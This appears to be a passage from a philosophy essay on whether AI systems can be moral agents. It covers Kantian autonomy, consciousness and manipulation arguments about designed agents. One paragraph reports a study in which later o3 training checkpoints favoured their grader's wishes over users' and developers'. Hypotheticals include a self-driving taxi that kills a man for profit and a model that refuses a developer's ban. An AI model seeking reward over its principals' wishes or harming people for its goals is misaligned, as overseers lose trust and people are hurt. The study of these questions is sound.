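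The best-known experimental evidence comes from a 1995 study in which the psychologist James Blair tested 10 psychopaths and 10 other offenders in two high-security British hospitals. He described moral transgressions, such as one child hitting another, and conventional ones, such as talking in class, and asked whether each would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine. Unlike the other offenders, the psychopaths did not make this distinction, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

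Blair expected the psychopaths to treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules. They made the opposite mistake, treating talking in class as wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they wanted to show the staff that they had learned the rules. If he was right, their answers are poor evidence of what they believed.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a 2012 study to avoid this problem. They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and a comparison group who were not in prison. They told participants how many of the acts were moral violations, so nobody could make a good impression by calling everything morally wrong. An offender's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he sorted the acts, but some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say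 that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

The 2012 study is larger than Blair's and its method is better, so Blair's result shouldn't carry much weight. But sorting acts correctly may require only knowing how other people classify them, and Véliz already accepts that psychopaths know this. The 2012 study is therefore evidence against the claim that psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs from other wrongs, but it doesn't show whether they appreciate what makes an act morally wrong.

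Neither study can settle what a machine would need to be a moral agent. All the participants were conscious and could feel pleasure and pain, so the results bear at most on moral emotion. Even if psychopaths had failed both tests because they lacked certain emotions, this would only show how humans come to understand morality. Deaf children often have difficulty learning to speak, but a speech synthesiser produces sentences without hearing anything. A machine can also pass the test without being a moral agent. Semler says in her thesis that language models can separate moral from conventional violations by learning statistical patterns, and she doesn't think they are moral agents.

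### The epistemic challenge

People rarely ask whether a colleague is conscious before blaming him for a broken promise. Several philosophers have built an argument on this fact, which Gudmunsen calls the epistemic challenge:

1. Humans don't know whether other agents are conscious.
2. If they don't know this, their judgements about who is a moral agent can't depend on who is conscious.
3. If those judgements don't depend on who is conscious, consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency.
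4. So consciousness isn't a condition of moral agency.

The first premise is too sceptical. Other people have brains and evolutionary histories like ours, and they cry out when they burn themselves. The best explanation is that they feel pain as we do. Gudmunsen agrees that we know other humans are conscious. We may already assume that the colleague is conscious, which would explain why we don't ask.

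The third premise has a different problem, because something can be a condition even if nobody can check whether it is met. Himma replies that if moral agency requires consciousness, we can't be justified in calling something a moral agent until we are justified in calling it conscious. Leonard Dung, discussing the similar question of which beings have moral status, notes that water would still be H₂O if most samples of it were impossible to test.

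Gudmunsen answers by imagining a planet where half of the watery liquid is H₂O, half is another compound, XYZ, and nobody can ever tell them apart. The inhabitants call both "water". It would be more natural to say that their word covers both liquids than that they are wrong half the time. In his view, "moral agent" similarly can't refer to a property that we could never detect in anyone else.

The inhabitants of that planet have no sample that they know to be H₂O, whereas we know that billions of moral agents are conscious. Gudmunsen sees that this weakens the challenge, so he limits it to non-humans. He concludes that there can't be a consciousness condition for them, because we don't know whether many of them are conscious. He thinks it would be unjustifiably human-centred to keep a condition that we can apply reliably only to our own species.

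He considers an apparent counterexample from *Star Trek*. Viewers never doubted that Worf, an alien, could deserve blame, but a whole episode examined the status of Data, an android. The philosopher Marc Champagne takes this as a sign that people trust flesh more than machinery. Gudmunsen's explanation is simpler. Worf is played by a human actor in facial prosthetics, so viewers respond to him as they would to a human being. They would be much less sure about the show's sentient gas. (Data is played by a human actor too, so the explanation doesn't account for the different treatment of the two characters.)

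The narrower challenge still rests on confusing a condition with the evidence that it is met. A consciousness requirement would apply equally to a human, an alien and a computer, even though we can more easily tell whether the human meets it. Murder, for example, requires intent. If a killer leaves no evidence of what they intended, prosecutors may be unable to prove murder, but intent is still required.

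Gudmunsen compares people who keep the consciousness requirement to physicists who keep Newton's mechanics even though it can't explain quantum events. But Newton's mechanics makes wrong predictions about very small particles, whereas we just can't apply a consciousness requirement to a machine until we know more about whether it is conscious. That is inconvenient, but it doesn't make the requirement mistaken. The challenge does count against critics who are certain that machines can't be moral agents because they aren't conscious. If we can't tell whether a machine is conscious, this argument justifies only doubt about its moral agency. Véliz admits that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, though she thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says they do.

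David Papineau and Peter Carruthers argue that our concept of consciousness may apply equally well to a way of functioning and to the kind of brain activity that produces this functioning in us. Humans have both, so we never had to choose between them. A machine might function in the right way without any neurons, and there would then be no fact for us to discover about whether it was conscious.

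Gudmunsen uses this as further support for his challenge, since nobody can know a fact that doesn't exist. But many useful conditions have borderline cases. Children don't become old enough to be responsible for telling lies on an exact day, but that doesn't show that maturity is irrelevant to responsibility. If Papineau and Carruthers are right, and if moral agency requires consciousness, some machines may be borderline cases of moral agency, and no experiment would settle whether they are moral agents.

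## Kantian autonomy and machines

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that a moral agent must give itself the moral law, and many Kantians deny that a machine could do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, he also held that the supreme principle of morality is a principle of rationality, so all immoral actions are irrational. Computers are good at finding inconsistencies, and some philosophers have proposed programming them with Kant's principle. Kennett thought that Kant's picture of morality, in which people act from respect for reasons, suits people who lack empathy, and it might seem to suit an unfeeling machine even better.

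### Laws an agent gives itself

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes behaving according to a law from acting on the idea of one. A stone falls according to the law of gravity without having any idea of it. A rational being can consider a principle, judge that it ought to act on it, and then do so, a capacity Kant calls the will.

Kant claims that moral laws bind an agent only because the agent gives them to itself. If a trader keeps her promises only because she is afraid of being sued, Kant would call her will heteronomous, meaning that something other than itself, in this case fear, rules it. If she keeps her promises because her own reason requires it, her will is autonomous.

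Kant thought reason gives everyone the same law, so autonomy doesn't make morality a matter of taste. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, read Kant as holding that people are the source of the law's authority over them, but not of the law itself. On this reading, the trader makes the rule against false promises binding on herself, though she didn't invent it.

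To an engineer, by contrast, a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous if it can map a new flat without an operator, even though it makes no judgment about whether floors ought to be clean.

### Acting from duty

A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. A full statement of it gives the circumstances, the action and the purpose. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent needs valves, but the company has run out of money. The agent could act on the maxim "When we can't pay, I will promise to pay in 30 days, in order to get the goods."

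A categorical imperative is a command that applies to people whatever they want, unlike "Pay early if you want a discount". Kant thought there was ultimately only one, which he stated in several ways. The formula of universal law is to act only on maxims that we could also will to be laws for everyone. The formula of humanity is to treat people always as ends and never merely as means.

Kant also cares about why someone complies with the moral law. His example is a shopkeeper who doesn't overcharge inexperienced customers. If the shopkeeper is only protecting his reputation, he acts only in accordance with duty. He acts from duty only if he charges a fair price because it is right, and he is then motivated by respect for the law. Ware (2014) points out that Kant describes this respect as a feeling, but also insists that acting from respect is simply recognising the law's authority. A machine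 without feelings has a much better chance of meeting the second description.

### The false promise as a program

*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers 2006) examines how a computer might apply the categorical imperative. Kant's ethics attracted Powers because it produces rules, which computers can mostly handle. A simple program for testing the purchasing agent's maxim might work like this. Let Nx mean that buyer x can't pay, Px that x makes a false promise, Bx that suppliers believe x, and Gx that x gets the goods on credit.

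1. Someone enters the maxim: when N is true, do P in order to bring about G.
2. The program turns it into a law for every buyer: ∀x (Nx → Px).
3. It adds two facts about trade. If every buyer who can't pay makes false promises, suppliers stop believing anyone who asks for credit: ∀x (Nx → Px) → ∀x ¬Bx. And nobody gets goods on credit unless suppliers believe them: ∀x (Gx → Bx).
4. It supposes that the purchasing agent, a, can't pay and gets the valves: Na ∧ Ga.
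5. It looks for a contradiction. The law and the first fact imply ¬Ba, while the agent's success and the second fact imply Ba. The program rejects the maxim.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* gives the same reasoning in words: if everyone adopted the maxim, they would destroy the practice of promising that it relies on.

The second and fifth steps require only logic, but the result depends on the facts in the third. Without them, the program would find no contradiction and would approve the false promise. In another paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers raises the worry that such a consistency test may be vacuous because it forbids only obviously contradictory maxims.

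Powers considers three ways of understanding the test. On the first, which he calls mere consistency, the machine deduces what to do from the facts. The second adds commonsense reasoning, using a "nonmonotonic" logic in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, if the supplier holds the company's delivery van as security, it may hand over the valves without believing the promise, so the program would have to withdraw its second fact about trade. The third, coherency, treats moral deliberation like the revision of beliefs. A machine that already accepted "Pay your debts" would have to give up either that rule or the new maxim, and consistency alone wouldn't determine which.

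The program also needs to sort maxims into forbidden, permissible and obligatory, although its test has only two results. One solution is to test the opposite maxim as well. Everyone could refuse to make false promises, but not everyone could make them, so refusing is obligatory. Everyone could pay by bank transfer and everyone could refuse to, so paying that way is merely permissible.

The duty to help others is harder to program. A world in which nobody helps anyone involves no contradiction but, as Benossi and Bernecker explain, Kant argues that we couldn't will it. That is plausible for human beings, because we all need help at some point. A machine that never needed help might have no reason to object, so a programmer would have to tell it what people need.

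### Who describes the maxim?

The purchasing agent could pass the test by describing its maxim more narrowly: "When we can't pay, and the supplier is called Hartley and sells blue valves on a Tuesday, I will make a false promise." If everyone adopted this maxim, hardly anyone would act on it, and suppliers would go on trusting buyers. Kant can reply that a maxim is the principle on which someone really acts, and that the day of the week has nothing to do with why the agent is lying. But the program can't reject the narrow maxim on these grounds, because it has only the description that someone entered.

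In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) suggests using transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to decide which facts belong in a maxim. People do this with practical judgement, and Sanwoolu thinks transformers can do something functionally equivalent. A current model could probably identify the valves' colour as irrelevant. However, the maxim it writes down may not be the one that produced its action, just as a good explanation for a verdict may not have influenced it. The program might then approve an honest-sounding maxim while the agent acted on another.

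Schönecker considers a related argument against machine judgement in *Kant's Argument from Moral Feelings* (2022). Kant pointed out that applying a rule can't always require another rule, because the series would never end. At some point, one just has to see that a case falls under a rule. Computers have only rules to work with, so they might seem unable to do this. Schönecker doesn't defend the argument, because human judgement may itself be a quick, unconscious weighing that follows rules.

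The formula of humanity is even harder to formalise than the formula of universal law. *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (McDonald 2022) discusses a proposal by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson to write Kantian ethics in deontic modal logic, the logic of obligation and permission. McDonald objects that a machine needs ethical insight to recognise who counts as a person and what it is to use someone as a mere means, and that formal rules don't supply this insight.

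Even a perfect program would check only whether the agent's conduct accorded with duty, but that is enough for some purposes. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) recommends that engineers aim at what Kant called duties of right instead of duties of virtue. Duties of right concern whether an action is compatible with everyone else's freedom. People can fulfil them from any motive, so a self-driving car could fulfil them too. Sanwoolu likewise thinks that AI can follow Kant's principle without being a moral agent.

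### Freedom and the "alien hand"

Schönecker thinks a Kantian can quickly rule out machine agency. On his account, moral obligation presupposes freedom from natural causes. The laws of physics determine what a computer does, so it has neither this freedom nor practical reason, by which he means the power to know and will what is good.

But the laws of physics also govern brains. Kant made room for human freedom by claiming that people belong both to the natural world and to a "world of understanding" outside natural causation. To exclude computers, Schönecker has to explain why they can't belong to both worlds too, not just point out that they are physical.

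Kant also says in the *Groundwork* that a being which can act only under the idea of freedom is, for practical purposes, really free. When the trader decides whether to make a promise, she has to treat the decision as hers to make, even if she believes in determinism, because she can't decide by waiting to see what she does. It is unclear whether the purchasing agent treats its decisions this way or only calculates an output, and training it to write "I am free to refuse" wouldn't answer the question.

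In his later *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant considers a thinking automaton that is conscious of acting spontaneously but is mistaken, because an "alien hand" directs everything it does. Benossi and Bernecker conclude that being autonomous matters more than being conscious of it. Human beings could be mistaken in the same way. Kant replied that we know we are free because we are aware of being under the moral law. A Kantian who denies freedom to machines therefore has to show that they lack this awareness.

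The alien hand also suggests the simpler objection that other people give machines their ends. The purchasing agent buys valves because the company wants them. A human buyer does the same, but she can also set her own ends, and she can resign. Kant regarded the capacity to set ends as part of being human, and an agent that could only work out how to achieve other people's ends would lack that capacity.

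Benossi and Bernecker argue that a machine can't give itself the moral law, whether programmers write the law in or the machine learns it from data. Yet on their own reading, an autonomous agent only has to make the law binding on itself. They say that robots seem unable to do this, mainly because robots follow rules blindly. That is a fair description of a welding robot, but it is less convincing for an agent that can state its rule, apply it to an unfamiliar case and notice that it has broken the rule.

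### Duty without inclinations

For Kant, the moral law is a command only for beings who might disobey it. Human beings have inclinations, such as a shopkeeper's wish for easy money, that can conflict with duty. God and the angels have "holy" wills, which always agree with the law, so duty doesn't apply to them.

Having no inclinations for duty to overcome would not by itself show that machines aren't moral agents, because a holy will has nothing to overcome either. Machines may well have something like inclinations, too. Benossi and Bernecker note that a self-driving car may face a conflict between protecting human life and a lower-level rule about comfort. They conclude that a robot agent would resemble a human being more than an angel, and would need some way for the moral law to affect it. Kant thought that moral feelings, including conscience and self-respect, play this role in people.

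Schönecker builds his main argument on such feelings. He thinks we work out what our duties are by reasoning, but know that they bind us only through the feeling of respect. Computers feel nothing, he argues, so they can't know that the moral law binds them. The purchasing agent could calculate that a false promise fails the test without understanding that it ought not to make one.

His reading of Kant is controversial. *Why Kant Is Not a Moral Intuitionist* agrees that respect makes us feel the law's authority, but holds that we know through reason that the law is valid. If that is right, an agent without feelings might still know its duty, although it would need something other than respect to motivate it.

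Holy wills are a further problem for Schönecker, since they are moral without having the feeling of respect. He replies that they at least have a will, whereas computers don't, because computational states aren't about anything. His argument then rests on intentionality rather than feeling, and functionalists reject its central premise. He also concedes that if minds evolved out of matter, a computer might one day have feelings. But he thinks this is very unlikely, and sees no more reason to credit a computer with a mind than to credit a sewing machine with one.

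### Would it be wrong to build one?

Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that building a Kantian machine would itself violate Kantian ethics. White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents the argument as a dilemma. If engineers fail to make the machine autonomous, it isn't a Kantian moral agent. If they succeed, they have created an end in itself and treated it merely as a means. They would also owe it rights and a status like ours, which Tonkens assumes they don't want to grant.

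Tonkens adds that engineers want a machine that always acts ethically, while a Kantian agent must be free to act wrongly. His example is a military robot that can't withhold fire when it receives sound orders. He takes this inability as a sign that the robot isn't free.

People who build an autonomous machine for a purpose don't necessarily treat it merely as a means. A couple may have a child partly because they want someone to take over the farm. They don't treat the child merely as a means if they also care about its good and let it choose another life. Similarly, whether makers treated an autonomous machine merely as a means would depend on what they did after building it. If a company made its purchasing agent work without any chance to refuse, and deleted it when a cheaper model came out, Tonkens's objection would be strong. White goes much further, arguing that morality requires us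 to create fully autonomous machines.

Tonkens's argument can't show that a Kantian machine is impossible, because it assumes that engineers who built one could wrong it. At most, it gives them a reason not to try. Benossi and Bernecker think it is permissible to prevent robots from becoming moral agents, since we can consistently will that everyone do so.

### Korsgaard on self-constitution

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, explains agency in terms that seem easier to apply to machines. On her view, an action must come from the agent as a whole, not just from an impulse inside it. People make themselves into unified agents by choosing principles and acting on them, which she calls self-constitution. If a trader made promises whenever she wanted goods and ignored them whenever a bill arrived, she would be acting on a series of impulses and would hardly count as a unified agent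 who had made a promise.

A functionalist can read this as a claim about how a system works. The purchasing agent would constitute itself as one agent if a principle settled conflicts between its goals and governed what it did afterwards. It would have to remember on the thirtieth day that it had promised to pay, and treat the promise as a reason to pay even if it could get more valves by spending the money elsewhere.

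Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, draws on Korsgaard's idea of normative self-government, the capacity to ask whether the grounds of our beliefs and actions are good reasons and to regulate ourselves accordingly. Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity requires commitments to norms, which differ from mere conformity to them. An agent committed to keeping its promises can still break one, but it must be ready to criticise itself and try to do better.

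He proposes a test of commitment that doesn't require finding beliefs inside the machine. A system is committed to a goal if, when its internal limits change, it adjusts its strategy to keep performing as well as its resources allow. For example, engineers could shrink the purchasing agent's memory. If the agent then started keeping a written list of its promises, that would be evidence of commitment, but if it forgot them, its commitment would be weaker.

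The test measures how firmly an agent pursues a goal, but a Kantian also wants to know whether the agent has judged the goal worth pursuing. A chess program might adapt its search when it has less memory without assessing whether it should try to win. An equally adaptable purchasing agent might persistently try to cheat its suppliers. Korsgaard's definition includes assessing one's reasons, which the test does not measure.

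### Dignity without sentience

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use the political philosopher John Rawls's theory, which avoids the question of whether anyone has Kantian freedom. Rawls held that people count as full and equal members of society if they have two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good (a view of what is worth pursuing in life). Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so an unfeeling AI system could in principle be a person.

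They think human dignity rests on our ability to reason morally and pursue our own vision of the good, not on "the qualities we share with shrimp". This is close to Kant, who also located dignity in rational nature. But they don't require an agent to escape natural causation, or to know the moral law through a feeling. They expect that if an artificial person ever exists, its designers will probably have given it the moral powers deliberately, and they don't think this would disqualify it.

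Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe that current systems have the two powers. A person exercises them over a whole life, and it is doubtful that a model running for a few minutes could do so. The purchasing agent gets a new task each morning, but to have these powers it would also need a lasting view of what is worth doing.

A Kantian could accept Rawls's conception of the person as an account of political standing and still deny that a machine that meets it acts from duty. Rawls designed it to be shared by citizens with different philosophies, so it leaves out the disputed claims about freedom and feeling that Schönecker relies on. It gives a reason to treat some unfeeling systems as persons without refuting Schönecker.

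### Making laws together

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepts Kant's idea that valid norms must be acceptable to everyone, but he doesn't think one person can test this alone. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone could approve it as a participant in a practical discussion. On this view, a purchasing agent that privately ran Powers's test would have left out the suppliers.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots can't take part in discourse as equals. People who speak sincerely claim that what they say is true and appropriate, and that they mean it. Habermas thinks these claims depend on the speakers' relations to the natural world, other people and their own inner lives. Monti denies that chatbots have such relations and calls them "linguistic machines", which perform like speakers without being communicative agents.

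His other argument is closer to Kant's concern with self-legislation. If developers ban a word, he says, a chatbot can't use it, contest the ban or revise it. This is true if a filter deletes the word automatically. But a model given the ban as a written instruction can often say what is wrong with it, and may refuse to follow it. The model usually can't get the ban changed, though. Even if it persuades a user that the ban is foolish, the ban will probably still apply in the next conversation.

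Powerless people can be moral agents. A junior clerk may have no say in her company's rules, but she can remember objecting to them and answer for following them anyway. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't do this. Giving it a memory and a way to challenge its instructions would meet part of Monti's objection, though he would still say that it doesn't share a world with the people it talks to.

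### Endorsing a rule one was trained to endorse

Suppose developers train the purchasing agent never to make false promises, and also to say that it agrees with this rule. Its agreement may be just another trained response. But the trader learned the rule from her parents, and that doesn't stop her from making it binding on herself. (Whether implanted values excuse an agent is a separate question.)

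A Kantian lawgiver accepts a rule because it could be a law for everyone, and so must be able to reject a rule that couldn't. Wanting to be moved by the rule, as in Frankfurt's account of second-order desires, is not enough, because a fanatic can want his hatred to move him.

Engineers could test whether an agent's endorsement of its rule is a product of training. They could train a second copy of the agent to make false promises when money is short, and to approve of doing so, then ask it what would happen if every buyer did the same. If the second copy recognized that nobody would sell on credit any more but defended its rule as confidently as before, the original agent's endorsement would look like a product of training too. If the second copy gave up the rule, and stopped making false promises even when nobody was checking, it would have some claim to be governing itself.

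An artificial system that rejects false promises might be relying on human writing, which mostly condemns them, so a better test would use an unfamiliar rule. Failing that test once wouldn't prove that the system lacked the capacity for autonomy, since people who grow up among swindlers may take years to question what they learned.

Passing such a test wouldn't prove that the agent acted from duty. Kant thought people can't be certain of this even about themselves, because self-love may have influenced them without their noticing. A Kantian therefore can't reasonably demand proof that a machine's motive is pure. Schönecker would answer that a being with no freedom and no feeling of respect has no moral motive at all.

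## Whether being designed rules out responsibility

Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot would be responsible even if it had every capacity critics require, because engineers would have given it its values. They base this doubt on Alfred Mele's argument that two people with matching minds can differ in whether they govern themselves.

### Ann and Beth

In Mele's example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but puts many things ahead of philosophy, and she settled on these priorities through years of careful thought. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. After failing to persuade her, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Neither woman knows about this. Beth soon works as hard as Ann, and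 when she thinks critically about her new life, she approves of it.

Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their present psychology is the same in every relevant way, the difference must lie in how they acquired their values. Frankfurt would disagree, because he thought an agent's freedom depends on her state of mind when she acts, not on how she came to have it.

Other people influenced Ann's values too, so Mele has to explain which kinds of influence are objectionable. He does this by classifying pro-attitudes, such as desires, values and goals. A pro-attitude is practically unsheddable if the agent's psychology stops her from doing anything that would remove it or greatly weaken it. It is compelled if it is practically unsheddable and she acquired it without using her own powers to examine and revise her values. It is innate if she had it when she came into existence,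 or if someone engineered it into her before she had any such powers.

Mele thinks a compelled pro-attitude isn't authentically an agent's own unless the agent arranged the compulsion. *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion* (De Marco, 2021) retells Mele's story of Pat, a mediocre father who felt guilty and spent years making himself a better one. Pat's values as a parent are now so strong that he couldn't change them quickly, but they are still his own because he made them that strong himself.

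Mele argues that a value can be both innate and compelled. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with values it cannot shed. The agent had no powers of reflection for the devil to override when he gave it the values, but Mele still counts the values as compelled.

### The argument about robots

Hakli and Mäkelä think that every robot is in much the same position as the devil's creature. Their argument is:

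1. An agent is responsible for an action only if the pro-attitudes behind the action are authentically its own.
2. A compelled pro-attitude isn't authentically the agent's own, unless the agent arranged the compulsion.
3. Every robot has at least one pro-attitude that its makers gave it, because otherwise it would do nothing. Even a robot that learns needs an objective, such as a reward function, which is a formula that scores its results.
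4. The robot can't shed this pro-attitude, so it is compelled.
5. This pro-attitude guides what the robot learns and therefore what it does later.
6. So the robot isn't responsible for what it does.

Hakli and Mäkelä accept that genes and upbringing may determine what people are like, and their argument is not the familiar complaint that robots are unfree because they follow a program. They think the kind of influence matters. They contrast the robot with the son of a tyrannical soldier, who takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary. The son didn't choose these values, but he is able to shed them. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uncomfortable, questions what he is doing and becomes a peace activist.

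However, people also have pro-attitudes that they neither chose nor can shed. Babies are born averse to pain, and nobody can stop minding pain by deciding to. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that evolution isn't an agent, because they agree with Mele that compulsion doesn't require an agent. They would have to say that the mercenary's later decisions aren't rooted in his infant drives in the way that a robot's actions are rooted in its reward function. This difference is plausible for a robot that calculates its expected reward before every move, but not for every kind of machine.

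### What training leaves behind

Suppose a lender trains a language model to collect debts. During training, a program gives each practice message a higher score if it persuades a simulated debtor to pay. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring messages more likely. The lender switches the scoring off when it puts the model to work, but the model still writes to debtors.

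Hakli and Mäkelä's third premise is therefore mistaken about machines of this kind. A trained model can act without a reward function to maximise, just as an adult whose parents taught him to say "thank you" by giving him sweets can keep saying it without expecting any. Training may have given the model the goal that debtors pay, the goal of following the lender's instructions, or a goal that nobody intended. The reward function helps explain how the model acquired its goals, but maximising it need not be one of them.

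Models sometimes learn to aim at pleasing whatever scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often. Training therefore seems able to strengthen reward-seeking, but a model doesn't need it to act, since the earlier versions also acted.

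On one theory of desire, the debt collector might not want anything. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) describes Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's view that a basic desire is a state of a learning system. To want people to smile at you, for example, is to have a system in which noticing a smile makes a positive learning signal more likely. A model whose weights no longer change receives no such signals, so this theory seems to imply that it has no basic desires once deployed. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument would then not apply to it. On the more common functionalist view of desire, though, the debt collector could easily have desires.

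The argument is easy to repair by replacing the reward function with values instilled by training:

1. Training gives the model its values before it is able to assess them.
2. The model can't shed these values.
3. An agent isn't responsible for actions rooted in values that it acquired in this way and can't shed.
4. So the model isn't responsible for actions rooted in them.

The second premise now needs evidence. Users can sometimes talk a model out of what it claims to value, but the next conversation normally starts with the same weights, so the old values return. A model can't change its weights just by thinking. But Mele's definition also counts indirect methods, such as giving up a bad habit by moving away from the friends who encourage it. An agent with the tools and permission to retrain itself might be able to shed its values this way.

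The computer scientist Simon Courtenage thinks that even this wouldn't free a machine. It would choose its changes by standards that came from its original design, so the designers' influence would never end. This objection proves too much, because the mercenary also judged his career by standards that he got from somewhere. If freedom required him to judge his values from a position that nothing had influenced, he couldn't be free either.

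### Professor Plum's four cases

Philosophers have mostly used stories about manipulation to attack compatibilism. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the best-known version, by Derk Pereboom. In each of his cases, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason about his situation. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he wouldn't have killed White without it.
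2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life so that he will later reason in this way and kill White.
3. Plum grows up in an egoistic society, which gives him the same tendencies.
4. Plum grows up in an ordinary deterministic world and develops the same tendencies without anyone manipulating him.

In all four cases, Plum responds to reasons and his decision fits his higher-order attitudes, so he meets the conditions that many compatibilists set. Yet it seems wrong to blame the Plum whose brain responds to the button. Pereboom argues that no case differs relevantly from the next. If he is right, neither the ordinary Plum nor anyone else in a deterministic world is responsible.

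Mele's zygote argument needs only one manipulated agent. The goddess Diana knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, and she wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will develop into a man, Ernie, who will perform the action that brings the event about. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. The argument is then:

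1. Ernie isn't responsible for the action.
2. Nothing that matters to responsibility distinguishes Ernie from Bernie.
3. So Bernie isn't responsible for the same action.

Ernie resembles a designed machine more closely than Beth does, because nobody interferes with him once he exists. His capacities develop normally, and he may think hard about what he values before he acts.

Developers can treat AI systems in ways that resemble most of these stories. An engineer who alters a model's internal activity during a task does roughly what Pereboom's neuroscientists do with their button. Training a model to have a certain character is more like programming Plum at the start of his life, and training it on millions of people's writing is a little like raising him in their society.

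If Pereboom's argument works, though, it applies to people as well as machines. In a deterministic world, it would excuse everyone, including the debt collector and the lender's staff. Hakli and Mäkelä want to excuse robots but not people, so they have to reject the argument at some point between the programmed Plum and the ordinary one, and explain what changes there.

### Accepting that designed agents are responsible

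Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument by starting with the ordinary Plum. Someone undecided about determinism has no decisive reason to excuse this Plum, so she should suspend judgement about him. If there is no relevant difference between neighbouring cases, she should also suspend judgement about the Plum whose brain responds to the button. This takes away Pereboom's starting point, though it doesn't prove that the manipulated Plum is responsible. McKenna also appeals to real people, such as new parents and religious converts, who report radical changes in themselves that they neither foresaw nor controlled. We don't usually excuse a convert's later actions on the grounds that her conversion took her by surprise.

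Two of Mele's characters make this reply harder to accept. Chuck worked at becoming wholeheartedly cruel and has murdered a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. The next day, she plans and carries out the murder of her neighbour George. McKenna holds that agents like Sally are as responsible as anyone else for what they do after the manipulation, but are responsible for fewer things, since Sally, unlike Chuck, is not to blame for having become cruel.

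Most people would still hesitate to blame Sally for the murder, perhaps because they confuse her responsibility with that of the psychologists, who are clearly to blame. But Mele's critics and defenders also discuss Natalie, who goes through the same change because of a strange electromagnetic storm over her house. Anyone who excuses Natalie too can't be reacting to a manipulator. Determinism isn't the source of the intuition either. De Marco and Cyr describe a similar victim in an indeterministic world, where it is open until the last moment whether she will kill one twin, kill the other or pass out, and many people would excuse her as well.

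Sally's case may be a misleading guide to machines, however. It is disturbing partly because a kind person has disappeared, and the old Sally would have been horrified by what the new one did. The lender trained its debt-collection model from scratch, so there was no kinder earlier version to lose.

Altehenger and colleagues accept that designed machines can be blameworthy, but in a weaker sense than most critics have in mind. They compare a taxi driver, Travis, with a self-driving taxi, Tesber, both of which care only about profit. Each comes upon a man lying in a narrow lane at night and runs him over, because stopping would take time and nobody will find out. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Travis's action is ruthless whether a bad childhood or evil neuroscientists made him ruthless, and that the same is true of Tesber's. They conclude that it is fitting to judge both ruthless and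 to disapprove of what they did. This is blameworthiness in what the philosophers call the attributability sense, and it doesn't imply that Tesber deserves punishment.

Those who blame the taxi, Tesber, for the man's death are right that a trait's origin doesn't change what the trait is. They want to avoid blaming toddlers and dogs, who also lack a desire not to kill people, so they point out that a toddler couldn't easily have had such a sophisticated desire, whereas Tesber's programmers could easily have given it one. But if a small change by the programmers would have saved the man's life, that seems to be a reason to blame the programmers, not the taxi.

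### Requiring the right history

Mele's own explanation of the Beth and Sally cases is that the manipulators bypassed them. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* explains bypassing as giving someone attitudes by a process that avoids her capacities for controlling her mental life. Brainwashing avoids those capacities, whereas persuasion uses them, as when Beth considered the dean's arguments and rejected them.

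This condition applies differently at different stages of a machine's training. Early on, the debt collector can't reflect on anything, so training doesn't bypass any ability to reflect. It is like the devil's creature, and Mele would ask whether it can later shed the values it acquires. Suppose it then develops the ability to assess its own conduct and concludes that frightening elderly people is wrong. If the lender finds that this scruple has reduced its income and trains it away, the lender bypasses that ability, as the dean bypassed Beth's.

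But bypassing can't explain why Ernie would be excused. Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass, and he acquired his values the same way Bernie did. Someone who relies on this condition must either hold Ernie responsible or find a different excuse for him.

John Martin Fischer holds him responsible. He and Ravizza require the mechanism behind an action to be the agent's own, and they hold that an agent makes a mechanism its own by taking responsibility for it. This involves three things:

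1. The agent sees itself as the source of its behaviour, and recognises that its choices have effects in the world.
2. It accepts that it is a fair target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude because of how it behaves.
3. It bases these views of itself on its evidence, in an appropriate way.

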